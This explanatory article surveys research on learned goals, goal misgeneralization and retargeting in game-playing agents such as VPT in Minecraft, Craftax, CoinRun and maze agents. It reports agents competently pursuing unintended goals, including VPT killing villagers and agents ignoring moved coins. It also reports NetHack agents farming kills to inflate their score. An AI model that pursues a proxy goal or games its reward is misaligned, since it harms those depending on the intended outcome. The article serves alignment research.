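# Learned goals and retargeting in agents trained on open-ended games

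## Open-ended games, learned goals and the idea of retargeting

An open-ended game has no single final objective. Players can pursue many tasks, many of which depend on earlier ones. Minecraft is the best-known example. A neural network that learns to play such a game is an agent, a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. During training, it comes to pursue some outcomes and ignore others. Retargeting means changing which outcome the agent pursues while keeping its ability to pursue outcomes. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Small game-playing agents are convenient for testing retargeting because researchers can run thousands of games and inspect every number the network computes.

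### Minecraft and Craftax

Minecraft puts the player in a large, randomly generated world of blocks and lets the player decide what to do there. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) say they chose the game for VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft agent, because it offers a very wide variety of things to do, build and collect. Prerequisites limit the order in which players can do these things. Hitting a tree for about three seconds yields a log. Logs make planks, and planks make a crafting table. The table gives access to most of the other technology, starting with a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Baker and colleagues report that a proficient human takes a median of about 50 seconds, or 970 consecutive actions at 20 frames per second, to make a crafting table. Diamond tools take more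 than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions.

A player who wants diamonds gathers wood only as an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps to reach something else. This makes it hard to infer an agent's goals from its behavior in these games. An agent chopping a tree may want the wood, a pickaxe or a diamond, and for the first minute or so its behavior looks alike in all three cases.

Crossing rough ground, staying fed and fighting off monsters are also useful for almost any task in the game, so an agent that can fetch iron already has most of the skills it needs to fetch coal. This makes retargeting seem feasible, since in principle only the target has to change and the navigation and combat skills can stay the same.

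*Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, built for research. The game extends Crafter, an earlier simplified Minecraft seen from above, with elements of the dungeon game NetHack. It has nine floors to Crafter's one, 19 kinds of creature to Crafter's three, and 43 possible actions. Reward, the number the agent receives in training for what it does, comes mainly from achievements. The paper gives their number as 65 in the text but lists 67 in a table. Each achievement earns reward only the first time the agent completes it in an episode, which is one full run of the game. Collecting wood, placing a crafting table and making a wooden pickaxe earn 1 each, making a diamond pickaxe earns 3, and entering the fire realm, far below ground, earns 8. The agent also loses 0.1 for every point of damage and gains 0.1 for every point it recovers.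 An action attempted without its prerequisites does nothing, so the agent has to discover the dependencies.

Craftax is open-ended in a looser sense than Minecraft, since its rewards add up to a score and a perfect run is possible. One of its designers needed about five hours of play to achieve one. But the score counts dozens of different accomplishments, and an agent can do fairly well in many different ways. Craftax also runs fast, at about a billion steps an hour on a single graphics card.

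### Learning by imitation and by reward

Training produces a policy, which is a function that maps the agent's observations to probabilities over its actions. Here the function is a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, so they change as the game goes on.

In behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, the training data are recordings of people playing, with the action they took at each moment. Training adjusts the weights to make those actions more probable, by reducing the quantity

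$$-\log \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $a_t$ the human's action at time $t$ and $o_1, \dots, o_t$ everything observed so far. Say a player stands in front of a tree and presses attack. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. Nothing in this process measures success. If the people in the recordings wander off to pick flowers, the policy learns to wander off and pick flowers.

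Reinforcement learning uses no recordings. The agent acts, rewards arrive or fail to arrive, and training makes the actions that led to more reward than expected more probable. (The usual algorithm in these experiments is PPO, proximal policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy.) Take a made-up reward scheme: 1 for the first log, 3 for the first wooden pickaxe, nothing for anything else. What counts for an action is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted:

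$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Matthews and colleagues used a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 for their Craftax baselines. If the pickaxe comes 100 steps after the first log, the return from that log onward is $1 + 3 \times 0.99^{100}$, or about 2.1. A second log, chopped right after the first, earns no reward itself, but the agent needs it for the pickaxe, and the return from that point is about 1.1. Training therefore strengthens wood-gathering well beyond what the reward scheme gives for wood, which is how an agent learns instrumental behavior that isn't directly rewarded.

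Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the agent happens to try. With Minecraft's ordinary mouse-and-keyboard controls, an agent already facing a tree needs 60 consecutive attack actions to get one log. Baker and colleagues estimate the chance that a naive random policy manages this at one in $2^{60}$, less than one in a billion billion. They therefore trained VPT by imitation first and then by reinforcement.

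### Three things that "the agent's goal" can mean

An agent's "goal" may mean the reward used in training, the outcome its behavior tends towards, or a representation of a target inside the network. The three may coincide in a well-behaved agent, but the made-up reward scheme is enough to make them differ.

Suppose the designer trains the agent only in worlds where trees are sparse, and it learns to chop any tree in view and, when there is none, to craft whatever the wood allows. In a sparse world the trees soon run out, so the agent makes its pickaxe and collects the full reward of 4. In a dense forest another tree is always in view, so the agent keeps chopping skillfully, collects wood that earns nothing after the first log, and never makes the pickaxe. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the training reward the "intended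 objective" and the reward that the agent appears to optimize the "behavioral objective". The term "learned goal" refers to the behavioral side, meaning the outcome a trained agent reliably steers towards, judged by its behavior across situations. An agent trained purely by imitation can also have a learned goal, although there is no reward to compare it with.

Two networks could both behave as the wood-gatherer does but work differently inside. In one, some pattern of activations stands for "log" as the present target, and the rest of the network steers towards whatever that pattern indicates. The other contains only a bundle of reflexes, such as turning left when a tree is on the left and attacking when a tree is straight ahead. Watching them in the forest would not reveal which is which, but only the first has a stored target that someone could overwrite. A network can also carry a pattern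 that tracks which item the agent will pick up next but that no later computation uses. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behavior as consistent with a goal when one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The paper states that this definition requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. Several goals can be consistent with the same behavior, as "get a pickaxe" and "get all the wood in sight" are in the sparse worlds.

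The forest case is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. This differs from the more familiar problem of a badly written reward, because the designer's reward gave nothing for extra wood and was not at fault. It also differs from incompetence, which the agent would have shown if it had met snow-covered trees and walked in circles. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), this second distinction matters because the remedies differ: if an agent plans with a model of its world, improving the model should reduce incompetence but may make the agent more effective at pursuing a wrong goal.

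Langosco and colleagues make "competent pursuit" precise by comparing two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the full record of what the agent did. One explanation treats the agent as optimizing some unknown reward $R$, the other as running some unoptimized policy $d$, which they call a device:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

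The $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities over rewards and over devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The forest agent qualifies because walking straight from tree to tree is far more probable if it is optimizing for wood than if it is acting at random. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system and also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, in the sense that a little tuning would bring out the capability. Their definition seems better for studying retargeting, which needs an existing capability to redirect.

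### Probes, steering vectors and ablation

Researchers use a few standard tools to look for goals inside a network. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict some property, such as the next item the agent will collect, from the network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. A steering vector is a direction $v$ that the experimenter adds to the activations $h$ while the network runs to change the agent's behavior, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen strength. Ablation replaces part of the activations with zero or an average to see which behavior depends on that part. Because steering and ablation change the activations, they can provide evidence about causes that a probe alone cannot.

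### "Retarget the search"

Alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the most ambitious version of the idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The first step is to find the system's internal concept that corresponds to the desired target. The second is to find its search process, the part that takes in a goal and plans how to reach it. The third is to set the input of that process to the chosen concept. Wentworth had advanced AI in mind, with targets such as "what the user intends", but in a Minecraft agent the target could be as simple as coal.

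He states two assumptions:

1. The system has an internal concept for the target. Wentworth bases this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds which learn about the same world arrive at many of the same concepts. A game agent needs much less, only some internal counterpart of coal or cows.
2. Training has produced a general-purpose search, one that accepts a wide range of goals and returns a plan for each, as a route-finder accepts any pair of places on the map. An agent made of wood-gathering reflexes has no such thing.

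The steps also rely on the assumptions that interpretability tools, the methods for working out what a network computes, can locate both the concept and the search, and that the search drives what the agent does.

Wentworth claims the scheme would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system ends up pursuing something other than what its training aimed at. He says it leaves open which target to choose, and he would not trust it with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects that engineers would have to write the target in the system's internal vocabulary rather than find it ready-made, and repeat the retargeting as training goes on.

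The most serious objections, raised in the comments on Wentworth's post, were to the assumption of a general search. Searching through plans takes a lot of computation, and training favors methods that take little, so a network may well rely on shortcuts that work for only one goal. One commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialized rules of thumb for judging who is winning. If its search were redirected toward having as many pawns as possible, those rules would become useless, as would its stored table of endgames. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide to any destination. The same is plausibly true of knowing how to cross a river in Minecraft, but hardly of a reflex triggered by seeing a tree.

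The exchange also raised a complication that matters for games with many prerequisites. A general search would call itself to solve subproblems. To get iron, for example, an agent first needs a stone pickaxe, and for that it needs stone. Overwriting the target in every call would wreck the plan. Wentworth proposed changing only the "outermost call", the goal at the top, and leaving the search free to set its own subgoals. His critic granted that a network could be built that way but still expected real systems to be tuned more closely to their training. Retargeting is still the last step of Wentworth's research plan in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, with understanding natural abstractions as the main bottleneck before it.

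Whether trained agents contain such a search is an empirical question, but retargeting does not strictly require one. An experimenter can change the activations without finding a search, change the weights, or build the agent from the start with an input that specifies the goal. Three tests show whether retargeting has worked, whatever the method.

1. The pursued outcome changes. An agent that used to go for wood now goes for coal, across many worlds and for more than a few steps. If it merely stops going for wood, it has lost one goal without gaining another.
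2. Competence survives. Sent after iron, the agent still makes the stone pickaxe it needs, keeps itself fed and stays out of the lava.
3. The experimenter can choose the new target freely. Switching the agent between outcomes that its training already rewarded is useful, but it is a much weaker achievement than sending it after something it never had reason to pursue.

A bundle of reflexes could pass the first two tests if the task was familiar and someone strengthened the right reflex. It would struggle if the target could be chosen freely, where a general search should do better.

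## What a Minecraft agent learned to pursue

VPT is a useful case for studying learned goals because it went through two kinds of training and OpenAI released the weights. In the first stage, the agent learned only to predict what human players do next. In the second, it earned rewards for obtaining items on a specific list. Comparing the agent before and after the second stage shows how far reward narrows what it pursues, but tests in unusual situations show that its goals are still hard to identify.

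### From web video to a policy

Behavioral cloning requires a record of which action the player took at each moment. The web is full of Minecraft videos, but they don't include the players' keypresses. Baker and colleagues worked around the missing data in four steps.

1. Paid players recorded their games together with every keypress and mouse movement. The researchers used 1,962 hours of these recordings, a mixture of ordinary survival play and sessions spent collecting as much wood as possible.
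2. On these recordings they trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that watches 128 consecutive frames and infers the action behind each one. The model sees what happened after an action as well as before it. If the inventory is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player must have pressed the inventory key. On recordings kept out of its training, the model got 90.6% of keypresses right.
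3. They searched the web for Minecraft videos and found about 270,000 hours. Filtering out other game modes and footage with overlays, such as the player's face in a corner, left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model then labelled every frame with its best guess at the action.
4. They trained a policy of half a billion weights to imitate the labelled video. It sees only the past, as small images of 128 by 128 pixels, and chooses mouse and keyboard actions 20 times a second.

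The scheme works because inferring an action from its effects is much easier than predicting it in advance. Baker and colleagues point out that to predict an action, the policy has to infer the player's intent from past frames alone. Someone walking toward a forest may want wood, or may be heading to a village behind it. The inverse dynamics model doesn't have to infer intent, and the researchers estimate that 100 hours of recordings might have been enough to train it.

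### What the agent does after imitation alone

Baker and colleagues let the imitation-trained agent play 2,500 one-hour games. It chopped down trees, turned logs into planks and occasionally made a crafting table. It also picked flowers and made dye from them, ate berries and mushrooms, hunted animals, killed zombies at night and took items from village chests. It swam, and it climbed by jumping and placing blocks under its feet. People do all of this in Minecraft videos, but little of it served a longer-term goal. The agent averaged 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the paid players averaged 5.44.

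*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports similar results from a later evaluation, which tested the imitation-trained VPT over 1,000 episodes as a baseline for a newer agent. VPT collected a log in 82% of episodes, made planks in 31% and a crafting table in 1.7%, and never made a wooden pickaxe. If a learned goal is an outcome the agent reliably steers towards, collecting wood is the best candidate here, although the agent usually makes nothing from it.

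Further imitation training can shift this behavior without any reward. Baker and colleagues continued training on videos whose descriptions suggested the start of a new game ("let's play episode 1"). The resulting early-game model collected 4.3 times as many logs and made 2.5 times as many crafting tables, but showed no new behaviors. They also trained an agent further on about 420 hours of recordings in which paid players had ten minutes to build a simple house, and many of those players began by making tools. This agent made 213 times as many crafting tables as before, and also made wooden and stone tools. In both cases, the agent reproduced the habits of the players it was trained to imitate.

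### Rewards on the way to a diamond pickaxe

For the reinforcement-learning stage, Baker and colleagues gave the agent the task of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new world. They worked backward from the pickaxe, listed what a player needs at each step and attached a reward to each item. They also rewarded coal, torches and a few spare logs, which they expected to be useful. The table lists all the rewards, and its last column shows each reward multiplied by the number of items that count.

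| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Most it can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
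| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | no limit |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | no limit |

An agent that collects everything up to the iron pickaxe earns a reward of 24, and three diamonds and a diamond pickaxe bring the total to 40. Limits on how many of each item are rewarded keep the agent from piling up planks when it should be building a crafting table. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen when an agent can keep earning reward for the easy part of a task. In a 2021 NetHack competition for agents, many of the high scorers stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly, because the game's score rewarded kills and the real objective lay far below.

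Reinforcement learning can also destroy skills. The agent starts out by earning rewards for logs and planks, and each update that improves its chopping may erase something it learned from video but has had no chance to use, such as how to work a furnace. Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained policy:

$$L = \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}}, \pi_\theta), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pt}}, \pi_\theta) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{pt}}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{pt}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}.$$

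Here $\pi_{\text{pt}}$ is a frozen copy of the pretrained policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and the sum runs over the possible actions $a$ in a given situation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two policies agree and grows when the new one takes some actions much less often than the old one did. For example, if there are only two actions and the old policy opens the inventory 10% of the time while the new one does so 1% of the time, the divergence is about 0.14. The coefficient $\rho$ starts at 0.2 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9995 after each round of training. It falls to about 0.03 over roughly 4,000 rounds, so the reward has a growing influence on training.

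The penalty also affects what the agent pursues. When the agent has not yet learned which action leads to more reward, the penalty pushes it toward what a human player would probably have done.

The same reward list produced very different agents depending on where training began and whether the penalty applied:

| Starting policy | Drift penalty | How far the agent got |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Some sticks, from breaking leaves; never reliable at logs |
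| Imitation of all the web video | Yes | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
| Early-game model | No | Crafting tables |
| Early-game model | Yes | Diamond pickaxes |

The agent in the last row made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players asked to make a diamond pickaxe did these in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. Researchers who study the behavior of "VPT" usually mean this agent. It trained for about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes and has about 250 million weights, half as many as the main imitation model.

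This agent's behavior is drastically narrower than that of the imitation-trained agent, which picked flowers and wandered. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretability in Action* that the narrower agent begins an episode by going to the nearest tree, chops four logs and then works through the crafting sequence, with little variation.

This routine doesn't exactly match the reward list. The list rewards up to eight logs, but Baker and colleagues note that the agent rarely collects the spare ones. It also rarely burns coal in its furnace, though the designers expected it to. Leaving the spare logs may be sensible, since collecting three more adds only 3/8 to the reward and takes time away from more valuable items. But someone who inferred the learned goal from the list would have predicted that the agent would chop more wood.

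At least three descriptions of the learned goal fit the routine. The agent may steer towards a diamond pickaxe and pursue everything else only as a means to it. It may steer towards each item on the list for its own sake. Or it may have no target beyond the next step, with each situation triggering the action that usually followed it in training. All three predict nearly the same behaviour in an ordinary game, so to tell them apart, researchers have to put the agent in situations that never arose in training.

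### Two tests with ambiguous results

In their first test, Jucys and colleagues started the agent with an iron pickaxe, facing both a tree and some diamond ore. A diamond earns about 20 times as much reward as a log, but the agent normally chops a tree first. It went for the tree in the first run and the ore in the second.

Two runs are too few to establish a preference, and even a thousand would be hard to interpret. The agent can chop the tree first and still mine the diamond afterwards. Training used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, and a log takes about 60 steps to chop, so the delay lowers the diamond's value by only about 6%. The set-up also combines cues that rarely occurred together in training. The agent starts in a fresh world with a tree in view, where it would normally have nothing, but it holds an iron pickaxe, which it would normally get much later. A better test would make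 the tree disappear when the agent touched the ore, and the ore disappear when it touched the tree, so that the agent could get only one.

In the other test, Jucys and colleagues examined what prompts the agent to make a crafting table. The trigger might be chopping for a while, seeing a tree's top log from below, or just having enough wood. They gave the agent enough logs for a table at the start. It ran around briefly, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the cursor, dropped them on the ground and went to look for trees.

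That behavior was rare. It happened on the first attempt, before the researchers were recording, and when they tried to capture it on video, they needed more than 500 further episodes to see it again. In most of the others, the agent used the logs and carried on with the task. So the agent can usually skip the chopping when it already has wood, which it could not do if it were following a rigid sequence. The first episode alone would have led the researchers to the opposite conclusion, because an agent after a crafting table should use the wood it has, while an agent repeating a sequence might get rid of the wood and start from the beginning.

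Such accidents are expected because the game samples an action from the policy's probabilities 20 times a second. One unlikely mouse movement can put the agent in a situation where it goes on to act differently. Jucys and colleagues call these tests anecdotes and compare them to stories of surprising animal behavior.

### The villager under the leaves

Image-recognition networks often identify objects by features that merely tend to accompany them. To find out whether VPT recognized tree trunks this way, Jucys and colleagues looked for something it might mistake for one. Villagers, the computer-controlled inhabitants of Minecraft's villages, can wear brown clothes. When a villager happened to stand under leaves, the agent sometimes attacked it, but stopped after the villager ran away.

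The researchers then replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager, boxed the villager in with four invisible barrier blocks so it could not leave, and put leaves and logs above its head. The agent headed for this "villager-tree" most of the time and often punched the villager. In roughly 30% of episodes it punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 blows.

In a variation, the agent could choose between two villagers under leaves, one on the left and one equally far away on the right. Over about 100 runs, it chose each villager about equally often. In several runs it ignored both and ran on to trees further away, and in one it turned around and went the other way.

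Jucys and colleagues also tried to fix this by blocking every attack to which the policy gave a probability below 99%. They chose a high threshold because the agent often gives attacking a probability above 99.99% when it faces a real tree. With the block in place, the agent stopped swinging at the air as it ran and no longer attacked the villager. It still chopped a tree, made a wooden pickaxe and picked up its crafting table for later use. Then it got stuck trying to dig down through the grass, presumably because it never gave that attack a probability of at least 99%.

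Using the threshold to redirect the agent does not preserve its competence, since an agent that can't dig will never find iron. But in this trial, which the researchers describe as preliminary, the policy's certainty was lower in front of the villager than it usually is in front of a tree, so something in the network responded to the difference between them.

### 140 versions of the same agent

All of these results come from one trained network. Jucys and colleagues write, "We are like a behavioral biology lab with a single rat." They suspected that another training run, with different random starting weights, might produce an agent that treats villagers differently. Baker and colleagues had trained each of their models only once because of the cost, and argued that deep learning results tend to vary little between runs.

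*MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) provides 140 fine-tuned versions of VPT to study, with more than 1,000 checkpoints saved during training and a set of tools for examining them. All the versions were trained with the same settings, using the procedure from *STEVE-1* (2023), which teaches VPT to follow short instructions. Only the randomness in training differed, in controlled ways.

Some runs differed only in the least significant bit of one starting weight, while others differed in all their starting weights and in the random choices about data. The agents from the single-bit runs behaved almost as differently from one another as the agents from the fully random runs. Training evidently magnifies tiny differences, so holding nearly every source of randomness constant does not produce the same agent each time.

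The agents in the collection are similarly capable at tasks like those in their training, but in one setting, one of them kills villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50% of the time. This is compatible with Baker and colleagues' remark about low variance, which concerned performance on familiar tasks. Nothing in training bears on villagers under leaves, so the agents can behave differently there. The 30% that Jucys and colleagues measured therefore applies to only one network, and a different training run could have produced an agent that killed villagers often or almost never.

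The network's internals are more stable. Attention heads select which earlier frames to draw information from, and researchers had already worked out what several of them do in VPT. *MultiSTEVE-1s* found that these heads keep their roles after fine-tuning, although how strongly they attend to the same important frame can vary substantially between agents and between checkpoints. Knowing which heads to examine in one agent may therefore help with related agents, even if the exact attention values differ. All the versions started from the same pretrained VPT, so the finding is weak evidence about agents trained separately from scratch.

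### A wrong goal or a failure to see

Jucys and colleagues and *MultiSTEVE-1s* both call the villager case goal misgeneralization, and both say that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because goal misgeneralization requires an agent to pursue the wrong goal competently. An agent that wants wood and misidentifies a villager has the intended goal but makes an error of perception.

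The argument that the agent learned a wrong goal starts with its training. In ordinary Minecraft, a brown upright shape under leaves is nearly always a trunk, so "get wood" and "punch the brown thing under the leaves" earned the same reward. At the villager-tree, the two goals call for different actions, and the agent follows the second. It competently finds its way to the villager, lines itself up and can keep hitting until the villager dies. This behavior meets Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires only that behavior be consistent with performing some task well.

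Another, more philosophical argument is that VPT's target is whatever pattern of pixels sets off the approach and the punching, since it has no access to wood apart from pixels. On this view, saying that it "really" wants wood credits it with a more accurate concept than it has ever displayed. A person who bites into a wax apple can discover the error and put it down. If the agent would never do the equivalent, calling its behavior an error reflects the observer's idea of what it should want.

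Jucys and colleagues' evidence mostly favors faulty perception. VPT normally checks its inventory after chopping at a tree. In one run it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, which was empty, as one would expect if it were treating the villager as a source of logs. The researchers also visualized how the fifth layer of the network's image-processing part responds to the scene, and found no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. Another analysis estimated which pixels most affect the agent's output. From a distance, these are more in the foliage than in the trunk, which would explain why leaves over a villager's head are so effective.

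Each of these findings has a weakness. The inventory check could be a habit that follows any long bout of punching. A distinction missing from the fifth layer may appear in a later one, and the 99% threshold suggests that some trace of it reaches the output. The agent's loss of interest in villagers that run away doesn't help settle the question, because a fleeing villager no longer looks like a trunk and is no longer a brown thing under leaves.

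Another difficulty is that Langosco and colleagues' definition requires the agent's reward to be low in the new situation. Punching the villager takes only a few seconds of a ten-minute episode, and in the one episode that Jucys and colleagues analyze frame by frame, the agent then looks up and chops the logs overhead, so its total reward may barely fall. People find the behavior alarming because a villager dies, but the reward list contains nothing about villagers. Even an agent that recognized villagers perfectly would not have learned to spare one that stood between it and a diamond.

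In a related case, the agent looks more like it pursued the wrong target. When Jucys and colleagues told STEVE-1 to "chop trees" near a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes tearing it down. Village houses contain a lot of wood, so the agent may have perceived the materials correctly but pursued wood rather than trees.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Training VPT to distinguish villagers from tree trunks should stop the killing only if VPT is confusing the two. If it has instead learned the wrong goal, replacing that goal could solve the problem. But an agent that confuses villagers with trunks would still do so in any new task that involved trees.

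To separate the two readings, researchers would need to know whether the network registers a villager when the agent attacks one. They could train a linear probe on activations from late in the network to distinguish villagers from trunks when both are under leaves. If the probe failed, that would favor faulty perception. If it succeeded, researchers could then strengthen the "villager" signal while the agent plays. If the attack stopped, the agent was pursuing wood and its villager signal had been too weak. If the attack continued despite a clear villager signal that was shown to change the agent's behavior elsewhere, the target itself would be wrong.

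Simpler behavioral checks would help too. Testing the agent with a villager held still in the open would show how much the leaves matter. Putting a cow or a stone pillar under leaves would show whether the agent attacks anything in that position, even things it treats differently elsewhere. Watching whether the agent learns from its mistake would be less useful, because VPT's memory covers only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. An agent that moves on to a second villager-tree may no longer remember what happened at the first.

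The evidence is thin, but it currently favors faulty perception as the explanation for the original case. The *MultiSTEVE-1s* agents could help test this because they differ so much in how often they kill villagers. If the agents that kill more often also distinguish villagers from tree trunks less well in their internal representations, perception accounts for the difference. If all the agents distinguish them equally well and some attack anyway, the agents have learned different targets from nearly identical training.

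## How training decides which goal an agent carries into new situations

When several goals would earn an agent the same reward in training, the reward can't determine which one the agent learns. That depends on which features the network learns most easily, what it learned earlier, and how often training includes situations where the goals require different actions. Researchers have studied these influences mainly in mazes and simple platform games, where they can train hundreds of agents and know in advance which goals an agent might confuse.

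### CoinRun

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin, which earns the only reward. In the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places the agent could reach, the agent still dodged the monsters and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

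An agent that runs right will bump into many coins by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with that of a policy that ignores the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, while a policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

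Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, calculating how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Their trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that, so the coin may have weakly influenced the agent even though "go right" dominated.

PPO, the training algorithm, trains a policy together with a "critic" that estimates future reward, and the critic's estimates suggested yet another target. Across 950 images, they were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right, away from where the critic's estimate was highest. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

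A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Maze agents needed more variety. Those that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in the upper-right corner of a maze kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. Later work looked inside agents of this kind.

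Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without showing the agent any new rewards. Their method, ACE, uses the agent's observations from 50 levels with moved coins to construct two candidate rewards that match on the training levels but differ on the new ones. A person looks at one image for each candidate and picks the correct reward, and the agent then trains on it for 100,000 steps. This agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of the two candidates, with no human choice. ACE is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check.

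Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to Minecraft because the reward has a prerequisite. An agent in a maze earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent had learned to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the agent comes across keys more often than it earns a reward.

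### Mazes with one goal after another

Each of these experiments shows one way a goal can go wrong. To look for general patterns, Brown and Young trained 298 agents on different goals and measured what each pursued afterwards (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

The mazes are 8-by-8 grids, newly generated for every episode. The goal is an object with a color (black, red or blue) and a shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring), which makes 12 possible goals. The agent sees an image of the maze and moves one cell at a time. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 200 steps.

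Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents. The remaining 190 agents trained with a distractor, a different object that gave no reward.

Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new color, green, and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, for a total of about 8.2 million across all agents. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

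Nothing in training determines how an agent that learned to find red crosses should choose between a green ring and a black diamond. It might choose erratically. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, such that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Suppose an agent's scores are 2 for a red cross, 0.5 for a blue ring and −1 for a black diamond. The cross scores 1.5 more than the ring, and the ring scores 1.5 more than the diamond, so the agent should choose the higher-scoring object 82% of the time in each of these pairs. The cross scores 3 more than the diamond, so the agent should choose it over the diamond 95% of the time. If the agent usually chose the diamond over the cross instead, its preferences would be circular, and no set of scores could describe them.

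Brown and Young estimated the scores from three quarters of each agent's pairs, using the Elo method used in chess ratings, and then predicted the agent's choices in the remaining quarter. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences are therefore fairly consistent, even between objects they never saw in training. This result describes only their behavior, since a set of reflexes could produce similar scores.

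### What the agents came to prefer

Some features are more salient than others, meaning that agents trained on an object with those features later pursue them more strongly. Shape usually mattered more than color. For example, the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and pursued diamonds only weakly. The cross was the most salient feature, and black, which is also the color of the maze walls, was the least.

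Langosco and colleagues got the opposite result in their own maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which matched the original goal in color but not shape, in 89% of 102 trials. The two teams used different network designs and different objects, and either difference could explain the discrepancy. Brown and Young's red diamond is another exception, so the preference for shape over color seems to be a tendency of particular networks and images, and a poor basis for predicting what an agent in another game would learn.

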